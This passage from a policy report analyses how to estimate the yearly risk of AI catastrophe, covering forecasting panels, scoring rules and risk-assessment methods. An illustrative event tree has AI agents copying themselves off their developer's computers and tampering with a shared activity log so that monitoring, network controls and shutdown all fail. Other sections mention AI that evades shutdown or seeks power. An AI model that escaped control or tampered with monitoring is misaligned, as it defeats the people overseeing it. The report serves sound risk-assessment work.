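| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 0.4% |
| MIT panel, 2025, for dangerous capabilities only | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years | 21.5% | 4.8% |

The highest rate is about a thousand times the lowest, but much of that difference comes from the choice of event. The MIT study's definition is closer to the harm event that LEAP's panel expects by 2050 than to the death of a tenth of humanity, which is itself very different from extinction. However, the two groups in the tournament differed by a factor of eight on the same question.

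### Whether the forecasts show the danger ending

A single average can't tell the adviser whether the rate will fall. For that, we need forecasts for several dates. If the chance of catastrophe is P₁ by the year t₁ and P₂ by a later year t₂, the survival formula gives an average yearly rate between them of

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\ln\left(\frac{1-P_1}{1-P_2}\right)$$

LEAP's panel answered about four and a half years before the end of 2030, so a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by then averages 0.07% a year. The chance of having avoided one falls from 99.7% in 2030 to 98% in 2050, an average risk of ln(0.997/0.98)/20, or 0.09% a year.

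| LEAP's median expert | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario assumed | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Slow AI progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid AI progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

When the panel assumed no particular scenario, the yearly rate in its forecasts did not clearly fall this century. If the median answer for 2050 had been 1.7% instead of 2%, the rate would have been about 0.07% in all three periods. When the panel assumed rapid progress, the rate halved after 2050 but stayed slightly above the government's limit of 0.1%.

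The rate in the first row is below the limit throughout, but this is a poor reason to lift controls now, because the row reflects uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. By 2030 the government will know much more about that. If progress turns out to be rapid, the panel's answers imply a rate of 0.21% for the next two decades, about twice the limit, compared with about half the limit if it turns out to be slow.

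These rates also come from the medians of the answers for each date, which may not describe what any one expert believes. On a panel of three, for example, the first expert might give a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and still 2% by 2100, the second 0.1% and 5%, and the third 10% and 10%. The medians are 2% and 5%, as in LEAP, and imply that the danger continues after 2050, but the first and third experts think it ends by then. To avoid this, an analyst would have to calculate each expert's yearly rates first and then combine them.

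A fifty-year average can also hide a fall in the yearly risk. If the estimated chance of catastrophe rises from 2% by 2050 to 5% by 2100, the risk could be a steady 0.06% a year, or 0.3% a year for ten years and almost zero for the next forty. In the second case, the acute risk period would end in 2060. Organisers who want to know when the danger will end should ask for the chance of catastrophe in each decade, given that none has happened before it.

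This timing could matter a lot in the summit survey. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate more than 90% of jobs would exist by 2033. The survey had no question about how attendees spread their 25% risk over time, but if they expected half of it to come by the end of 2040, the yearly rate until then would be about 0.9%, more than twice the average in the table.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

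Forecasters normally have a reason to answer honestly because someone will check their answers. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives probability p receives a penalty of p² if the event does not happen and (1 − p)² if it does. Someone who believes the chance is 5% minimises their expected penalty by answering 5%. But if the event is extinction, nobody will be around to apply the second penalty, so a forecaster minimises their expected penalty by answering zero, whatever they believe.

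If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasters to trust. If one forecaster gave extinction by 2100 a 0.1% chance and another gave it 5%, both thought survival was likely. Someone who had trusted them equally should then be only 51% confident that the first forecaster, rather than the second, was right. To favour the first by 20 to 1, that person would need about 60 independent questions like this one, with no catastrophe in any of them.

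The tournament tried to solve this with reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting the median answer of another group. If forecasters expect the other group to be looking for the truth, their best prediction of its answer should be their own best estimate.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of reciprocal scoring. The first randomly assigned forecasters to one of three groups. Those paid by reciprocal scoring were more accurate than those who simply gave their opinion. They were about as accurate as those paid for being right, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. According to the review, however, the experiment was closer to a related method, which scores people against a stand-in for the true answer. The second study used reciprocal scoring on an outcome that nobody could observe, so it demonstrated the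 procedure without testing its accuracy.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing, even when the number they agree on is wrong. The tournament's briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. A forecaster who expected others to start from that number could earn more by staying near it, even if they had good reasons to think the risk was much higher or lower.

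The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. They may have judged the evidence better, or they may just have known what a typical participant would say. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

A good record on settled questions might be a better reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk. The tournament lets us test this because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened.

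Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

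Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as "nothing will change" or "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports using panels for short-range questions, though even the median did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

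Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The adviser therefore can't use their short-range records to choose between a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction.

Still, the AI results are a reason to raise the superforecasters' low estimate. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. Progress has been faster than they expected, so they should now find that assumption more likely. It is unclear how much to raise the estimate, because the four results come from one fast-moving field and are not independent.

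LEAP's experts seem to have made a similar mistake. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from later results that these forecasts substantially underestimate progress. If the panel has also underestimated progress more broadly, its yearly rate for the rapid scenario deserves more weight than it gets in the panel's overall figure.

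### What would change minds

Participants in the 2022 tournament divided their time among dozens of questions, so some readers suspected that they had not thought enough about AI. The institute therefore brought 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

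The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

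The project also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether the testing organisation METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If both sides updated as they predicted, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, so most of their disagreement would remain in 2030.

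Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

The skeptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. The skeptics spread the risk fairly evenly over the millennium, which works out to about 0.04% a year. The concerned group expected most of it before 2100. If all of it fell before then, the rate would be about 0.7% a year until 2100 and zero afterwards.

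The more worried group forecasts a period of acute risk that ends, while the skeptics forecast a smaller risk that continues for centuries. An adviser who shares the skeptics' view could call today's yearly risk tolerable, but would have little basis for claiming that the world had reached existential security.

The best cruxes from one project explain little of the disagreement, but better questions might explain more. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would significantly shift their estimates of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates.

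The researchers scored each question by its value of information, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. A question scores poorly if it asks about an event that would completely change someone's mind but is extremely unlikely, or one that is likely but would barely change it. The researchers expressed the score as a share of what the forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

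Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Across all dates, the highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and people would fail to respond effectively. It had 6.3% of the value of the oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites.

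The second-highest score, 3.6%, went to a question about AI systems taking rights away from large numbers of people by 2030. For example, an AI system might freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Such events might give some warning of gradual disempowerment, which produces few ordinary incidents that could be counted.

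These scores come from only eight people, who made difficult forecasts very quickly. They also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually will. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while experts also wanted to know whether developers had made AI systems reliably follow human intentions. The same event could therefore persuade one group but not the other.

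The adviser could still use the method by writing down in advance which events would raise or lower the estimated rate, and by how much. If one of these events occurs and the estimate does not change, the government can ask for an explanation.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to be useful for policy. They made this case in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and reissued it with a new preface in October 2026. They worry that people naturally trust a number more than a vague statement, even when the number is only a guess, but they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

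Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. A car insurer can use records of past accidents, though its estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it compares. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also deduce the risk from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgement, which all four panels provided.

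They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, especially if the burdens are heavy and fall mainly on some groups. Their example is restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download. They don't think a speculative probability is a good enough reason to ask people to give up the benefits of such models. They don't object to forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

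The elicitations support much of their criticism. A change in wording shifted the public's median estimate by a factor of 750,000, and accuracy on settled questions did not indicate whose risk estimate to believe. But their conclusion also applies to low estimates, so anyone who considers the summit's 25% too unreliable to justify controls would have the same reason not to use LEAP's 0.07% a year to justify lifting them.

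A government also can't avoid judging the risk. If it lifts its controls, it is betting that the danger is small enough, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Stating the number lets others examine the bet and object to it. People can demand an explanation for lifting controls as well as for keeping them, since those who would die in a catastrophe could reasonably ask why the government had allowed the risk.

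The exact figure may not matter when deciding whether to take AI risk seriously. One skeptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. But the figure does matter to a government with a limit of 0.1% a year, because LEAP's average rate is below that limit and the rate from the summit survey is about four times the limit.

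*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than one number. Lohn shares the worry that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one third. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

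Lohn calls the first of these limits, 1/6, the Belief in a star and the second, 4/6, its Plausibility. For a catastrophe, an expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, which gives the probability of one third.

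Lohn applies this to the 2023 project, where the two groups began with probabilities of about 0.1% and 25%. Both could have had a Belief of 0.05%. The skeptics would then have had 49.95% certainty that no catastrophe would happen, and the concerned group only 0.15%, with ignorance making up the rest. The groups would have disagreed only about the evidence for safety. Nobody asked them the extra questions, so we don't know whether this describes them, but the concerned group's arguments suggest that it did see more evidence of danger.

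Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%, because both provide evidence of danger and no evidence of safety. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.15 × 0.2/(0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8), or 4.2%, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. These rules treat the experts as independent, so they would count the same evidence twice if both had read the same papers.

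Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures because they have had more practice with probabilities. He would therefore still ask experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it will not.

The second question is especially useful for deciding whether the danger is over. Two advisers could both report a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. One might have 49.95% certainty of safety, 0.05% certainty of catastrophe and 50% ignorance, while the other has 0.999% certainty of safety, 0.001% certainty of catastrophe and 99% ignorance. The first adviser has substantial evidence that the world is safe, but the second has almost none, and the government should want much more before it lifts its controls.

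## Building an estimate from the ways a catastrophe could happen

An assessor can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by working out how one could happen, estimating the chance of each step and calculating the total. By contrast, an expert who gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 may be reporting little more than an overall impression. Engineers call the step-by-step method probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and nuclear regulators use it to score near misses. It suits AI because it can produce an estimate for an event that has never happened. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman recommends it for nuclear war for the same reason, and adds that drawing the paths can reveal routes to disaster that nobody had noticed.

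### From a list of hazards to a yearly rate

The assessor starts by listing hazards, the things that could begin a path to catastrophe, such as an AI agent with an aim nobody gave it or a terrorist group with a capable model. The final estimate leaves out any hazard missing from this list, however dangerous it is. Existing classifications can help. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) points to one by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, which sorts the ways AI might kill everyone into classes and gives scenarios for each.

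The assessor then draws the paths from each hazard to harm. An event tree starts with an event and splits at each safeguard that might stop it from causing harm. The branch where the safeguard works ends safely, and the branch where it fails continues. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as "nobody noticed the agent", and traces back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

Each step gets a probability, assuming every earlier step on the path has happened. These figures can come from test results, counts of precursors and expert judgement. Multiplying the figures along a path gives that path's yearly rate, and adding the rates for all the paths gives the total.

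In this example, which uses invented figures, AI agents sometimes try to copy themselves onto computers outside their developer's control, and three safeguards are meant to stop them.

| Step | Invented figure | Yearly rate of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents try to copy themselves out | 10 times a year | 10 |
| Monitoring software misses the attempt | 10% | 1 |
| Network controls fail to block it | 10% | 0.1 |
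| The response team fails to shut the copies down | 10% | 0.01 |
| The copies go on to cause a catastrophe | 1% | 0.0001 |

This path has a rate of 0.01% a year. If an engineered pandemic adds 0.03% and a war that AI sets off adds 0.02%, the total is 0.06%, which is within the government's limit of 0.1%.

But suppose all three safeguards rely on the same activity log, and in 5% of attempts the agents have tampered with it, which makes all three fail. In the other 95%, each safeguard fails independently about 5.3% of the time. Someone testing any one safeguard would still find that it fails in 10% of attempts. But all three now fail together in about 5% of attempts instead of 0.1%, and the rate for this path rises from 0.01% to 0.5% a year, five times the government's limit.

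The multiplication went wrong because the assessor used each safeguard's overall failure rate. Once the monitoring software has missed an attempt, the network controls fail 53% of the time, and once both have failed, the response team fails 95% of the time. Multiplying 10%, 53% and 95% gives the right answer, but the assessor would have to know about the log to find those figures. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the number of safeguards is less informative than what they depend on.

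Adding up the paths can also give the wrong total. A war in which escaped agents play a part might be counted under two headings, which would make the total too high. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that one danger can feed another, for example when competition between companies weakens the safeguards against misuse. An assessor who estimated each path in isolation would then get too low a total.

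### Attempts to apply the method to AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (first released in 2021), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands how to gain power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
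| Building versions that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, or roughly 0.1% a year if spread evenly over the period. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so the estimate is mainly of historical interest.

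Carlsmith also warned that the list of premises could bias the result. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so longer lists tend to produce lower totals. Someone who gives every premise 90% gets 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. And a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, which makes the product a lower bound for the danger from power-seeking AI. A short list, however, can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he acknowledged that he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

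More recent work has focused on how to structure the assessment. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why the method engineers use does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find the failure rate of each and combine them, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like this. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

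Assessors who use the framework look for hazards by going through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card for the system.

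Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, but the uncertainty grows each time they are multiplied, as it did with the scores for the July attack on Hugging Face. A report card built from such bands could show which dangers deserve attention first, but it would rarely show whether the total risk is below a particular limit.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces six dangers from a hazard to an event to its consequences, and deliberately leaves out the probabilities. The six are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin's aim is to find the points where a safeguard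 could interrupt each path.

Chin classes the weapons path as linear because each step leads directly to the next. Other dangers can involve feedback, as when a small disruption spreads through a tightly connected supply chain until the whole chain fails. Event trees handle linear paths much better than ones with feedback. A tree for gradual loss of control would need a branch for each of thousands of small decisions, many of which make the next one more likely.

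Sienicki and Sienicki also decline to give a probability of extinction. They offer an accounting identity that any such estimate has to satisfy:

$$p_{\text{existential}} = p_{\text{cat}}\,(1-Q) + p_{\text{other}}$$

Here p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment if one happens. The last term, p_other, covers permanent losses without such a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment.

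The identity holds for any values and does not assume independence. Suppose p_cat is 2%, Q is 90% and p_other is 0.5%. The total is 0.2% + 0.5%, or 0.7%, and an adviser who looked only at catastrophes would miss most of it. The existential risk from catastrophes can also fall while Q, humanity's chance of recovering from one, gets worse. If new safeguards halve p_cat to 1% but mostly prevent disasters from which humanity would have recovered, Q might fall to 85%, yet the existential risk from catastrophes would fall from 0.2% to 0.15%.

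### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose an assessor allows for every shared cause and concludes that the rate of catastrophe is one in a million a year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the assessor's argument is sound. Write m for the rate if the argument is sound, r for the rate the assessor would fall back on if it is not, and ε for the chance that it is unsound. The rate that matters for a decision is then

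$$h = (1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,r$$

If the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the yearly risk would be 1% in that case, the total yearly risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times the assessor's figure of 1 in a million, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw in the argument.

The fallback rate is the rate the assessor would have used without the argument. Someone who would otherwise accept the LEAP experts' average of 0.07% a year would get a total of about 8 in a million, far lower than the total for someone whose fallback is 1%.

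Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model too narrow. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, such as the confusion between metric and imperial units that cost NASA a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

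$$1-\varepsilon = P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{model} \mid \text{theory}) \times P(\text{calculation})$$

For an AI assessment, suppose these are 90%, 80% and 99%. Those figures seem generous, because nobody has a reliable theory of how advanced AI will behave. The argument then has a 71% chance of being sound. If the fallback rate is 1% a year, the chance of a flaw alone contributes 0.29% to the yearly risk, almost three times the government's limit.

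Retractions and surveys of errors give some evidence of how often published arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Not every serious flaw leads to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error in the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The higher figure comes from a survey that found flaws in about 11% of statistical results in two elite journals. Most of those were rounding or copying mistakes, which need not overturn a conclusion, so 1 in 10 is probably too high for a serious flaw in a careful physics paper, though it may well be too low for a model of AI catastrophe.

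We can turn the formula around to find how sound a model has to be. The claim that the rate is below a limit L requires (1 − ε)m + εr ≤ L, so when r is larger than m,

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{L-m}{r-m}$$

For a model that gives one in a million a year, the largest acceptable chance that it is unsound is as follows.

| Limit on the yearly rate | Fallback rate of 0.1% | Fallback rate of 1% | Fallback rate of 10% |
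|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | any | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |

With a fallback rate of 1%, a model that is 90% likely to be sound can support the government's limit of 0.1%. To support 0.001%, the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable band for an event that kills a tenth of people, a model would need a chance of being unsound below about 1 in 1,100. No current model of AI risk seems to come close to that.

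Doubt about a model that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million raises the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, uncertainty about an argument could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. For example, doubt about a model that gives a 99% chance of catastrophe lowers the estimate.

Critics also say that the same reasoning would cast doubt on the safety of dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out every flaw in the argument that it is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to cause a disaster than not dropping it. Pointing out that their own argument may be flawed doesn't help the critics much either. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion and their method puts it at one in a million, someone who is 90% sure that the method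 is wrong should still estimate about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example above falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in a million. Physicists did something like this for the LHC, when people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and that if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two AI assessments would not be independent if both assumed that a model behaves the same way outside a test as inside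 it.

### How nuclear predictions compared with accidents

Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a model against smaller, more common accidents that it predicts. Nuclear power has the longest record for such a test, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of operation by 2012. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared that record with the predictions of plant risk assessments. There had been more accidents than predicted, even at the upper end of the predicted range, which was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radiation.

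| Event | Predicted number | Observed number |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core | About 1 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radiation | About 0.1 | 2 to 4 |

The observed numbers depend on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one event or three. Sornette and colleagues warn against broad conclusions from so few accidents. If one case of core damage was expected, three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The releases are harder to explain by chance, because if 0.1 were expected, two or more would happen about 0.5% of the time.

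A list of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents that caused a death or more than $50,000 in damage provided more data. Losses above $1 billion had been about a hundred times as frequent as the risk models implied, though the curves used in the comparison came from early studies that specialists already suspected of understating extreme accidents. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju 2016, *Science & Global Security*) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian methods. It found that, under some simplifying assumptions, the accident record rules out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, and that reasonable allowances for changing safety standards do not alter the result.

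*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that specialists in these assessments think it a mistake to compare them with accidents of every kind, because most assessments cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. This is a fair defence of the method. Sornette and colleagues call such assessments very useful for improving a plant's safeguards, and say that for many years experts have not regarded them as estimates of the true risk. But these limits also mean that the published rate left out much of the danger. The models treated each reactor as a single unit in an ideal environment, whereas the tsunami at Fukushima struck several reactors at once. An adviser who says that the world is safe needs an estimate of the total risk, including whatever the assessors left out.

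The old record may overstate today's nuclear risk. Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents costing at least $20 million became significantly less frequent after Chernobyl, and that their median cost fell by nearly three-quarters after 1979. But over the same period, the most extreme accidents came to make up more of the danger. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents on their list.

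Nuclear engineers knew how often their pumps and valves failed, but they still underestimated how often large releases would happen by a factor of about 20 to 40. If an estimate of 0.01% a year for AI were too low by the same factor, the actual risk would be 0.2% to 0.4% a year. It is hard to see why AI assessors would do better with far less data, though there is no reason to expect their error to be exactly the same size.

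### What developers say about their own models

AI developers also assess their own systems, sometimes by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. For example, the claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe might rest on tests showing that it lacks the necessary abilities, or on evidence that safeguards would stop it if it tried. If the developer can establish both, the second argument may hold even if the first fails.

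Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current AI assessments often leave their assumptions undocumented, so outsiders cannot tell where a safety claim stops applying. A good safety case states its assumptions, but they may still be false, so the formula for unsound arguments applies to safety cases as well as event trees.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at its release. Some include an overall risk rating. In 2026, Anthropic's rating rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The increase is useful information, since companies have little reason to exaggerate the danger of their own products, but its size is harder to interpret. If "very low" means 1 in a million a year and "low" means 1 in 10,000, the risk has risen a hundredfold, but if they mean 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, it has only doubled.

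Even numerical ratings would not add up to a worldwide rate. Adding up the risk is fairly simple for nuclear power, because reactors are similar and mostly fail separately. A release rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year comes to about 0.4% a year for some 400 reactors. The actual frequency has been much higher. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the chance of an accident at the top of the international severity scale at 14% in five years, or about 3% a year, though this estimate is based on only two accidents.

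Adding up the risks is much less reliable for AI models, because they interact, share methods and remain in use after their successors appear. Suppose ten developers each report a risk of one in a million a year, which adds up to 1 in 100,000. If all ten rely on the same test for dangerous behaviour, their reports do not independently confirm one another, because a flaw in the test would affect them all. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test does not work, in which case each developer's true rate is 1% a year and the world's rate is nearly 10%. Averaging over both possibilities gives about 0.1% a year, a hundred times the sum of the published figures.

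A rating for one model can still supply a probability for one branch of a tree that covers the whole world. To complete the tree, an assessor would also need to know how many such models are running, what they control and which paths to catastrophe involve several of them at once.

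## Tracking indicators on a dashboard

A risk model describes the world at the time it was built, and it can be out of date a week later if a developer releases a more capable AI system. To notice when the risk changes, a government could use a dashboard to track indicators, which are measurable quantities that tend to move with the hazard rate.

### Choosing indicators and thresholds

A useful dashboard covers danger (what AI systems can do and tend to do), protection (how well people can stop them) and exposure (how many systems are running and what they control). The thresholds in these examples are invented.

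| Kind | Example of an indicator | Raise the alarm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Share of test runs in which an AI agent copies itself to another computer | Above 1% |
| Protection | Share of staged break-ins that a developer's monitoring catches | Below 90% |
| Exposure | Number of AI agents that can change settings on the power grid | Above 1,000 |

Exposure belongs on the list because wider use can raise the total risk even as each system becomes safer. McCaslin and colleagues scored questions by how much the answers would change a forecaster's mind, and the dashboard's builder could choose indicators the same way.

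The builder should set the thresholds before any readings arrive, just as a government should set its limit before it sees the risk estimate. The thresholds also have to allow for chance. If a dashboard has twenty independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by chance in a given month, about 64% of months will have at least one false alarm. Thresholds that are harder to cross would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real warning signs.

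Next, the builder must decide how to combine the readings. An average can hide a serious weakness. A world that scores 9 out of 10 for low danger, 9 for low exposure and 1 for protection averages 6.3, which looks acceptable. Reporting only the worst score prevents this, but the dashboard shows no improvement until the weakest area improves. Multiplying the number of dangerous attempts by the chance that protections fail better represents how harm happens, but it requires the same uncertain figures as an event tree.

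Whichever rule the builder picks, the dashboard helps estimate the yearly risk of catastrophe only if someone has estimated how much that risk changes with the readings. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) does this for one danger, using estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A government that tracks those abilities knows in advance that, in the experts' judgement, the risk would be five times as high if models gained all of them, and that a pass on the virology test alone would mean a smaller increase.

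### What a reading is worth as evidence

Here, a world is secure if its hazard rate is within the government's limit and dangerous otherwise. Suppose a good reading on some indicator appears in 80% of secure worlds and 40% of dangerous ones. The reading is then twice as likely in a secure world, a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds that the world is secure. If the adviser initially puts the chance that the world is secure at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), the reading raises it to 33% (odds of 1 to 2).

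A bad reading appears in 20% of secure worlds and 60% of dangerous ones, so it cuts the odds that the world is secure to a third of what they were. With this indicator, one bad reading outweighs one good one, and an adviser who reports only the good readings will seriously mislead the government.

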